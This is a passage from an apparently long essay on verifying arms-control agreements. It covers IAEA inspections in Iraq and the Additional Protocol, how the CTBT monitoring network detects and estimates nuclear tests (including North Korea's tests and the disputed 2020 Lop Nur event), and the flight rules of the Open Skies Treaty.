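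Iraq now told the inspectors about the crash programme and said that its centrifuge work had taken place at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, as the IAEA had suspected. At the end of the visit, Iraqi officials led them to a store of documents at a chicken farm belonging to Kamel. Iraq said that he had hidden the papers without the government's knowledge and had threatened technicians who might talk. Dillon and Baute found this unlikely, but the IAEA did not challenge it because it wanted Iraq to keep providing information. These papers and earlier finds gave the IAEA an almost complete set of the programme's 1,574 technical reports. Kamel had helped mainly by making his former colleagues afraid of what he might say, and a meeting with him added little.

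The IAEA then rejected Iraq's 74-page declaration of its nuclear past and, after two years of discussion, got one of more than 2,000 pages including appendices. A former inspector wrote in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that each new Iraqi declaration turned out to contain new lies, and that inspections became less productive as the good intelligence ran out and fewer defectors came forward.

Relying on foreign intelligence services also caused political problems. Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that intelligence officers had worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams, and newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. UNSCOM had its own reason to be interested in those services, because it believed they were hiding the weapons. But they also protected Saddam, so information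 about how Iraq concealed things could help someone kill him. Some scholars now think that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive searches of the late 1990s mainly to protect Saddam and that the sites it blocked held no weapons, though inspectors who were kept out could not have known this.

UNSCOM pulled its staff out in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The IAEA depended on UNSCOM for transport and other support, so its team left too. By then the IAEA had told the Security Council it saw no sign that Iraq had ever built a nuclear weapon or still had the physical means to make useful amounts of bomb material. It added that "no indication" of forbidden work was not proof that there was none. It thought Iraq had probably kept documents, and the country still had its trained scientists.

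### Four years of guesswork, and a war

The IAEA still had some access to Iraq. The IAEA (2002) reported that a team had visited Tuwaitha that January, as others had in the two previous years, to check stocks of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium under its seals. Iraq cooperated. These were ordinary safeguards visits and, like those of the 1980s, they gave the IAEA little information about the rest of the country.

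With no inspectors in Iraq, staff at the IAEA's Iraq office, by then run by Jacques Baute, studied commercial satellite pictures. From May 2002 they also reviewed contracts for goods that Iraq wanted to import, looking for parts that a bomb programme would need. Neither source could show what was happening inside a building. Defectors could invent stories, and nobody could check them without inspectors in the country. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute argues that, lacking better evidence, people adopted the most pessimistic reading of vague intelligence. He also thinks the IAEA had publicised its findings badly. Few people in government had read its technical reports, and by 2002 many officials who had followed the case in the 1990s had moved to other jobs.

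Inspectors returned in November 2002. The IAEA had spent the previous four years organising its records of Iraqi sites, equipment and personnel, and a new UN body called UNMOVIC had replaced UNSCOM. In the first two months the two carried out more than 350 inspections with prompt access and found no forbidden weapons, according to the Sanctions and Security Research Program, an American research group. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Security Council in January 2003 that he would have reported a "smoking gun" if his teams had found one. But Iraq had still not given a full account of its past programmes.

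On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The IAEA had examined two of the best-known claims to the contrary. It had found no sign that aluminium tubes supposedly meant for centrifuges were for anything but rockets, and it had concluded that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. ElBaradei asked for more time to finish the work, but the invasion began on 20 March.

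The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States formed to find Iraq's suspected weapons of mass destruction, could search the whole country and question captured officials. It found no stockpiles. Its 2004 final report, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq had essentially lost its capability in 1991 and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. The inspectors had been right about the equipment, but their methods, such as testing river water, could hardly have detected Saddam's intentions.

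How much the error had to do with verification depends on why the United States went to war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into a security school, which thinks the motive was fear of weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, a longer inspection would probably have changed nothing, whereas on the security school's view the war was a failure to accept good evidence. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, judged that the nuclear and chemical threat was largely knowable at the time. It noted that nuclear plants, unlike chemical or biological ones, are large, expensive, dependent on imports and very hard to hide.

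### Why Iraq could not prove a negative

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1995 that inspectors can sometimes prove a violation beyond doubt but can never definitively establish compliance. In Iraq, one hidden calutron would have proved a violation, but inspectors could not prove compliance however many empty buildings they searched, because there were always others they had not searched. The IAEA told its members in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable when inspectors tried to prove that easily hidden things were absent from a whole country.

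Iraq had made its own case much worse in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying a lot of equipment and many documents to conceal what it had owned. When it later wanted credit for getting rid of them, it had few records, and no inspectors had witnessed the destruction. Inspectors spent months digging in the desert to count the buried remains. In June 1991 Iraq had set up a committee to reduce the effect of its NPT violations "to the minimum", and it never clearly explained the committee's role.

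Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo who has studied Iraqi sources on these years, describes in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) a leadership with two bad options. If Iraq disclosed something new, it confirmed that its earlier declarations were false and gave other governments another reason to keep the sanctions. If it kept denying, the gaps in its account remained, and so did the sanctions. Telling the truth would have done Iraq the least harm at the beginning, before it had issued a string of false declarations.

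She adds that the leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. This is a principal-agent problem, in which whoever gives an order depends on people with their own fears and interests to carry it out. A scientist with forbidden papers at home might reasonably wonder whether a new order to hand everything over was sincere, and what would happen to him if he obeyed. Braut-Hegghammer has also described arguments inside the Iraqi state about what to disclose and what to deny. So even a sincere decision to disclose everything might have produced incomplete declarations, with omissions that inspectors would have taken for deceit.

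An older explanation, which could have been true alongside the others, is that Saddam wanted his enemies to be unsure whether he still had the weapons. Under any of these explanations, inspectors would have seen much the same thing, a government that left gaps in its account and sometimes blocked their access.

Baute thinks the IAEA reached an accurate picture of the nuclear programme by the end of the 1990s, and he attributes this partly to Iraq's greater openness after 1995. He also lists technically strong inspectors, independence from political pressure and support from governments as conditions for success. South Africa volunteered in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and the IAEA verified the dismantling with far less difficulty than in Iraq. A government trying to show that it had kept the rules of a reflection period would want to keep its records and have witnesses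 present whenever it destroyed something.

### The Additional Protocol

The discovery of the Iraqi programme changed ordinary safeguards. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand a special inspection anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if they had reason to suspect unreported nuclear work. The next year the IAEA began a wider review. Some improvements, such as unannounced inspections at declared sites, needed no new legal powers. Neither did swabbing surfaces at those sites for particles left by nuclear work, as inspectors had done in Iraq. Going beyond the declared sites required governments to agree to more, and in 1997 the board approved a model text for this, the Additional Protocol.

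A state that accepts the Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material. Its declaration also covers:

- uranium mines and the plants that process the ore
- all the buildings on a nuclear site, whether or not they contain nuclear material
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even when it involves no nuclear material
- the manufacture and export of specialised equipment
- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

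Inspectors can visit these places to check the declaration, usually with a day's notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They may also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere. If a state cannot let them into the exact place, it must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or by other means.

Analysts measure the mix of isotopes in individual particles from a swab and compare it with what the declared process should produce. An unexpected particle can come from a secret experiment, a mislabelled bag or contamination in the laboratory. The IAEA therefore checks for its own errors before asking the state for an explanation.

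Baute believes that with these powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, since Iraq would have had to list every building on the site and let inspectors in. Work at the plants elsewhere would have been harder to detect. Tarmiya had no declared nuclear material, so the IAEA would have needed a reason to look there, such as a satellite photograph of its odd electricity supply or a tip from another government. Iraq also developed the explosive parts of its bomb at Al Qa Qaa, a conventional explosives factory. The Protocol concentrates on the fuel cycle, and its standard list would not have obliged Iraq to declare that work.

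Governments adopted the Protocol slowly at first. Australia brought the first one into force in December 1997 (IAEA, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, 2024), and in 2001 Dillon and Baute complained about the poor response. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a Protocol in force (IAEA, 2025). These include the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India, whose versions differ significantly from the model (NTI, 2021). The other 138 have both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol.

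The few remaining gaps in the Additional Protocol's coverage matter more than their number suggests, because the IAEA cannot draw its broader conclusion for a state until its Protocol is in force. In 2020 Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states that had both comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities. The Protocol was in force in 54 of them, and one more was applying it provisionally. Three had signed but not ratified a Protocol, and five had not negotiated one.

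### Judging a whole state

Before 1991, the IAEA deliberately applied the same checks to every reactor of a given type, wherever it was, and judged each plant more or less separately. Since 2004 it has moved to what it calls the state-level concept, in which analysts consider everything they know about a country's nuclear work together. As part of this, they estimate how long each route to a bomb would take, including secret routes.

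*Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, by Bytchkov and Carlson, sets out the underlying assumption that a violation will leave some sign, physical or in the available information, that inspectors ought to be able to detect. If they search properly and find none, they may conclude that the state is complying. That conclusion is only as reliable as the search, and Iraq passed every inspection in the 1980s, when the search was very narrow.

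Widening the search means collecting much more information. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), states send in about 700,000 lines of nuclear accounts a year and some 2,100 declarations under the Protocol. Analysts add scientific papers, patents, trade data, satellite images and reports of suspicious attempts to buy equipment. They also compare sources. For example, radiotherapy machines may contain depleted uranium as shielding, so the IAEA can check a state's declared uranium against a database of radiotherapy centres.

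Most of this still concerns equipment and materials, but analysts may now notice a nuclear scientist's publications, and in Iraq the IAEA also kept records on personnel. The group of people who might be noticed has grown from the staff of inspected plants to a larger technical profession, which is still a very small fraction of the population.

In 2012 several governments objected to the state-level concept. They said that the IAEA had not explained it properly or sought its board's formal approval, and that judging whole states could lead to subjective and politically motivated conclusions. Under the old rules, a government could see that its reactor was treated the same way as reactors in other countries.

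The IAEA replied that it used only six factors to tailor its checks, none of them political. The factors are the type of agreement and the latest conclusion about the state; its nuclear industry and technical abilities; the quality of its national accounting system; whether particular measures such as remote monitoring are possible there; its cooperation with inspectors; and the IAEA's experience of working in the country. The IAEA defines cooperation, which might seem open to favouritism, by such things as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get their visas. It also said that teams evaluate each state using set procedures, which reduces the effect of any one person's bias. After two years of discussion, its members passed a resolution requiring the IAEA to stay within existing agreements and consult the states concerned.

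Fixed factors limit what an analyst can hold against a country, which answers part of the objection. But intelligence from other governments can also start an inquiry, and those governments choose which secrets to pass on. A state with many powerful enemies is likely to attract more tips than one with powerful friends, even if the IAEA handles each tip fairly. The IAEA says such intelligence is a very small part of its information and that some of it has proved not to be credible. Carlson and colleagues think it has nonetheless been very important in most, if not all, of the cases where the IAEA found a state in breach. They advise treating every tip as questionable until inspectors have confirmed it independently.

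The Iraqi record supports checking foreign intelligence through inspections. In 1991 inspectors followed it to a convoy carrying magnets for enriching uranium, but in 2003 they followed it to tubes that turned out to be for rockets and to forged documents. They learned which tips to believe through their own work on the ground. Carlson and colleagues want governments to keep sharing intelligence with the IAEA, but complain that the agency publishes too little about its evaluations of states for outsiders to judge whether those evaluations are impartial.

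## Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

Inspectors found Iraq's calutrons only with the help of foreign intelligence, because a secret factory can look like any other from outside. A nuclear test is harder to hide. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the rock, and instruments in other countries can record them even if the government responsible lets nobody in. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, depends on this to verify its ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025), states carried out more than 2,000 test explosions before 1996, and the treaty's network has detected fewer than a dozen since.

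The treaty still has no legal force, because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. In the meantime, a provisional body in Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), has built and run the network.

### The stations

The International Monitoring System is planned to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The counts below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

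| Type | What it records or does | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, mainly to improve estimates of place and size | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive dust and, at some stations, gas | 80 | 73 |
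| Laboratories | Analysis of samples from radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

Another infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, passed certification on 5 October 2026, which should bring the total to 308. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) describes how the university's engineers crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat to build it.

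Some of the stations are in states whose nuclear tests the network might one day detect. China, for example, has an infrasound station that the CTBTO certified in 2025. A government could cut off the data from its own stations, but it could not stop a test's waves from reaching stations abroad.

Together, the stations send about 36 gigabytes of data a day to Vienna. One person wearing Bostrom's freedom tag could easily upload that much video in a day.

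### From a signal to a located event

Wind, surf and traffic constantly shake the ground, so software at each seismic station compares the average strength of the vibration over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Many primary stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area sometimes several kilometres wide. When analysts add the sensors' records, a real signal lines up and much of the noise cancels out. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives the theoretical gain as the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of sixteen can improve the signal-to-noise ratio fourfold.

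The stations send their data over a secure network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there searches for a place and time that would explain the detections at several stations. The fastest waves travel along the top of the Earth's mantle at about 8 kilometres per second, so if one station in the region records an event ten seconds before another, the source is about 80 kilometres closer to the first. With enough stations, only one small area fits all the arrival times.

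Analysts then check the computer's list by hand and produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Kitov reports that only about 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin come from that list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, including searches from scratch.

The data and bulletins go to the member states (CTBTO, 2025). The centre makes no accusations, and governments decide for themselves whether an event was a violation.

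### Bombs, earthquakes and quarries

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so most of its energy goes into compressional waves (P waves). In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger shear waves and surface waves. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares an American nuclear test in Nevada with a nearby earthquake, both recorded in Pasadena, California. Their local magnitudes were almost the same, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times larger.

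Depth also helps tell earthquakes from explosions, because nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres down. But the contrast between the waves is not always clear. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, point out that most rock is already under some stress. An explosion shatters the rock around it and releases that stress, which adds the kinds of waves an earthquake would make.

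Mine and quarry blasts are a smaller source of false alarms than they seemed when the treaty was under negotiation. Industry uses about five million tonnes of explosive a year, and Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, estimate that a few hundred blasts a year exceed 1,000 tonnes. If industrial blasts shook the ground as hard as nuclear explosions of the same size, analysts would have to examine thousands of suspicious events every year. The number of detectable blasts is about a hundred times smaller than such calculations predict, because miners usually fire many small charges with short delays between them, which breaks rock efficiently and makes the seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker. A few sites still produce strong signals from blasts of several hundred tonnes, and Khalturin and colleagues suggest that these may need special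 attention.

CTBTO analysts have also used the system to rule out a suspected nuclear test. After two small tremors in northern Iran in October 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had tested a bomb. The analysts found that both tremors were natural earthquakes.

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a large enough conventional explosion would produce the same waves. Proof that the explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive material. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters and check what they collect for isotopes produced by fission. Dust from underground tests usually stays trapped, so 40 of the stations are meant to have equipment to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep out through cracks. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had certified 26 of these systems.

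Tests sometimes release dust as well as gas. In 1970 a 10-kiloton American test called Baneberry accidentally threw radioactive dust into the air above Nevada. Usually much less escapes, and stations may take weeks to detect it or find nothing. A station in Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006. No station found any after the second test in 2009, and a station in Japan detected some 55 days after the third in 2013. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon too, so analysts use weather records to work out where a sample came from. They can conclude little from finding no xenon, because a well-sealed test may leak almost nothing.

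### How small a test the network can detect

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude, written *mb*, which measures the strength of its P waves after a correction for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. For hard rock, the relation is

*mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT. Khalturin and colleagues take these constants from a 1992 study by Frode Ringdal and others of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They say that the relation probably applies to the old, stable rock under much of North America and Eurasia. Another fit, in *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, is 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ *Y*, which gives nearly the same answer for small explosions.

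For half a kiloton, the logarithm is −0.30 and the magnitude is about 4.2. The CTBTO's official detection threshold is about half a kiloton (500 tonnes), roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to its head, Robert Floyd (CTBTO 2026).

This looks cautious for hard rock. Leonel's *Automatic determination of the detection threshold of CTBTO seismological network* cites a 2021 study that put the average threshold of the primary stations at about magnitude 4.0, which the formula converts to 250 tonnes. Leonel's own estimate is about 2.4 on a different magnitude scale, but it assumes that waves fade equally in all directions and that every station is equally sensitive. A threshold in tonnes also depends on the rock around the bomb, because in ground like Nevada's, which weakens the waves, a half-kiloton bomb would register only about magnitude 3.7.

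Detection also depends on where and when the bomb goes off. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System*, by Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, describes software that estimates every ten seconds the smallest magnitude at which at least three primary stations would detect an event with 90 per cent confidence. After a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen in March 2025, this threshold rose significantly at four former test sites for about half an hour. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka that July reduced the network's sensitivity for several hours. To use such a gap, a government would have to keep a bomb ready in its tunnel without knowing when an earthquake would come.

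These thresholds come partly from theory. Pennington and Price (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, instead use the record of which stations detected which earthquakes between 2004 and 2015. This has the advantage of reflecting how analysts decided what counted as a signal.

Some places are monitored much more closely than the average suggests. *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009), from the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR, describes an array in Norway that was exceptionally good at detecting Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk. NORSAR (1989) estimated that one array could detect explosions there as small as about 0.1 kilotons.

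### Six tests in North Korea

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The magnitudes below are from the Vienna data centre, and the yields are calculated from them using the hard-rock formula.

| Date | Magnitude (*mb*) | Yield from the formula (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 |
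| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 |

Published estimates for North Korea's first five tests are often two or three times higher than the formula gives, partly because North Korea probably buried its bombs deeper than the formula assumes, which weakens the signal. Patton and Randall (2014), in *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships*, also found that a surface-wave formula developed for Nevada gave yields about twice as large as those from P waves. Even the magnitude is uncertain. The US Geological Survey measured 6.3 for the 2017 test, which gives a yield of about 290 kilotons under the formula.

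It was clear that North Korea had tested a bomb. The CTBTO's network detected the first explosion even though it was probably close to the official detection threshold and many stations were still missing. As the CTBTO added stations, it narrowed the area in which a test must have taken place from about 800 square kilometres to about 100. The detections did not stop North Korea from testing, as it had never signed the treaty and had announced each test itself.

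### A formula from the wrong place

In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set on underground nuclear tests. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they had kept to the limit since 1976. In the years after 1976, the seismic magnitude of the largest Soviet tests rose from 5.8 to 6.2.

American analysts knew the yields of their own tests, so they had a good formula for Nevada. In the version that Khalturin and colleagues give, it is

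*mb* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*.

The Nevada formula converts a magnitude of 6.1 to about 490 kilotons, more than three times the 150-kiloton limit, while the hard-rock formula gives about 160. Nevada's hot, geologically active ground absorbs much of the P waves' energy, but the rock under Semipalatinsk absorbs little, so a bomb there registers about half a magnitude unit higher than the same bomb in Nevada.

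Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had helped demonstrate this difference in the early 1970s, in work that the Defense Department cleared for publication. He and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst, write that the government refused to accept the difference until 1977. The government then subtracted 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes, although the evidence by then supported subtracting at least 0.4, and never explained why.

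For a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives a yield of about 280 kilotons with a correction of 0.2, and about 140 kilotons with 0.45, the correction Evernden and Marsh preferred for Semipalatinsk. They say the Reagan administration based its claims of Soviet cheating on the smaller correction.

Long surface waves provided a check on the yields estimated from P waves. They pass through hot and cold regions with little difference, so they need no correction for the region. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as those from surface waves. A third method, based on how long P waves took to arrive, gave a correction of 0.45, with an error of 0.02.

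Evernden was defending his own discovery. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest recent Soviet tests were estimated at 155 to 195 kilotons, above the limit. He and Marsh thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain this. An excess of that size was also a much weaker basis for an accusation than a test at three times the limit.

The treaty would have given each side data on the other's test sites and the yields of some explosions there, but only after ratification. Doubts about Soviet yields were one of the obstacles to ratification, so the data that could have resolved those doubts were not exchanged. In 1988 the two governments addressed this problem with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists place instruments in the ground close to a bomb at its test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September. The speed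 of the shock wave through the nearby rock gave a direct measure of the yield, which seismologists could compare with the magnitude recorded at distant stations. A later seismic estimate put the Soviet explosion at 112 kilotons. The two sides negotiated a new protocol on checking yields and ratified the treaty in 1990.

Soviet scientists also published the yields of some older tests. NORSAR's researchers compared these with the records from Norway and found that the strength of one type of wave closely followed the published yields. Both sides in the American argument had been using the same magnitudes for Soviet tests but disagreed about what yields they implied, and some officials had a political reason to prefer the larger estimates.

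### A small signal near Lop Nur

Small explosions are harder to detect because their waves fade into the background noise before they reach many stations. They are also harder to identify, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones and analysts have little data to compare when only one or two stations record an event.

A state could also try to muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which seismologists call decoupling. The gas has room to expand before it presses on the walls, so less energy goes into seismic waves. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 review by the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the review, the best result on record cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, and the expected factor in hard rock was 20 to 40. The review also noted that a cheating state could not be sure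 how well the muffling would work, and xenon might still leak out.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide them. In 2019 the State Department had said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not allege a violation. China called the new accusation groundless and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others.

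Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as about 2.75. A second CTBTO (2026) statement that day confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so the data were not enough to identify their cause with confidence. The two statements are consistent, since a tremor too small to identify is not a detected nuclear test. The recording station was in Kazakhstan, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

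If the magnitude of 2.75 is right, the hard-rock formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes, although the formula was fitted to much larger explosions. Muffling by a factor of 20 to 40 would make the real yield roughly 110 to 220 tonnes, which would fit DiNanno's account. But a minor earthquake could produce the same magnitude, and if Khalturin and colleagues are right about mining, so could an ordinary mine blast of about 300 tonnes fired with the usual delays.

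Independent researchers at NORSAR found a small signal from the region with strong compressional waves, which is consistent with an explosion. They added that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, and that the two are especially hard to tell apart with data from only one good station. They said they could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined pictures of the test site and found nothing conclusive.

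Kitov reprocessed the network's records for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which searches for smaller signals with the same shape as the recorded waves of a known event nearby. He found 30 small events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June, while the official bulletin listed only one for all three days. Most occurred in the same part of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. His software produced the list automatically, so analysts would still have to review it, but it does show how many ordinary tremors could mask a secret test.

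The accusation could be true, but the public evidence does not prove it. American officials may have evidence that they have not released. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), an October speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, says that nobody has independently confirmed the American claims about very small tests by China or Russia. Outsiders could still check more than they could over Iraq in 2003, when governments argued about intelligence that outsiders could not examine. Within two days of Yeaw giving the time of the event, NORSAR had published its own reading of the signal.

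Floyd told journalists in April 2026 that the CTBTO was "way less confident" about tests below 500 tonnes and needed to do more there, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Later that year, the United States set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test, so that its analysts could learn to recognise one (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

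Tests this small are of some use to a weapons programme. According to the 2012 review, explosions under 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, and larger ones of up to a kiloton could help to improve designs. A hydrogen bomb test would be much too large to hide, since even the best muffling on record would leave a 100-kiloton explosion looking like one of more than a kiloton.

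### Inspections that nobody can request yet

The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle cases like Lop Nur. A member could request one, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve it. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, radioactive gas and disturbed ground, and could eventually drill. The CTBTO (2025) said when announcing its latest exercise that final confirmation of a test must still come from inspectors' findings on the ground.

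None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which will happen 180 days after all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories, but it cannot enter into force without those nine states, even if every other country joins. Its procedures for consultation and confidence-building also depend on entry into force. Only the monitoring network is operating, because states agreed to build it in advance.

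The CTBTO still rehearses inspections, and from 10 October to 20 November 2026 about 250 experts held a mock one in Namibia with 150 tonnes of equipment. It was the first on this scale since 2014, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). In an interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Floyd said that the organisers planted evidence in the desert, and that some participants played the inspectors while others played the suspected state or the states that had asked for the inspection. Russian experts took part, although their government had withdrawn its ratification of the treaty.

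An inspection would have to come soon after the event, because the most useful gases decay within weeks or months and aftershocks die away. Even if the treaty entered into force tomorrow, inspectors looking for traces of an explosion from June 2020 would have lost some of their best evidence. Drilling might still find longer-lived debris, but inspectors would need to know where to drill.

The dispute resembles the one over Soviet yields because the checks that could settle it depend on ratification by governments that distrust each other. Kimball proposes an arrangement like the one that worked in 1988. Without waiting for the treaty, the nuclear-armed states could agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that current work there follows the rules. Campaigners suggested this as early as 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature.

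## Observation flights and satellites: the Open Skies Treaty

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, governments let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their whole territory and photograph it. The flights come closer to watching people in general than nuclear-test monitoring or IAEA inspections do, because the crews photograph farms and towns as well as barracks. Test-monitoring stations record one kind of event, mostly from outside the country where it happens, and IAEA inspectors go to particular buildings.

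### From Eisenhower's offer to the treaty

At a summit in Geneva in 1955, President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that each country fly over the other to check that it was not preparing an attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected the offer, and little came of it until President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Like the test-ban treaty, it could take effect only after particular states had ratified it, in this case every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year. Russia and Belarus did not ratify it until 2001, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 2002.

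The treaty requires its members to admit observation flights but does not limit any weapon. A state can therefore break it by refusing a flight, but not by owning anything the cameras photograph.

### A flight, step by step

Each member must accept a set quota of flights every year. The United States had to accept 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which shared one quota as a group. Spain had to accept four, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). A state may not make more flights than it has to accept. It also may not take more than half of another state's quota, so one country could make at most two of the four flights over Spain. The United States planned 21 flights over Russia for 2020, the most the rules allowed, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a paper by an American,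 a German and a Russian expert who all wanted to keep the treaty.

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, sets the rules for a flight. The visiting state announces its arrival at least 72 hours ahead but doesn't have to reveal the route until it reaches the airfield, normally at least 24 hours before take-off. The host then has four hours to accept the route or propose changes. It can object because of the weather, the state of an airfield or a plan that breaks the rules. It can't use an objection to keep any point of its territory from being observed, even in areas closed to ordinary aircraft, and military secrecy is not a valid reason. The crew must finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving.

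Once the host knows the route, it has about a day to react, which is long enough to drive a missile launcher into a shed but not to hide an airbase or a camp with hundreds of tanks.

The host may inspect the aircraft before the flight, and may insist that the visitors use one of its own. If the visitors bring theirs, at least two host monitors and an interpreter fly with them. The camera openings stay covered on the way in and out, and only someone outside the aircraft can remove the covers. The crew may not record radio signals or transmit pictures from the air. After the flight, both sides watch as the film goes into a sealed container. The host gets a copy, and any other member can buy one at cost.

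### A limit built into the camera

Optical and video cameras on these flights must have a ground resolution no better than 30 centimetres. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate in the picture. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record heat, and three metres for radar.

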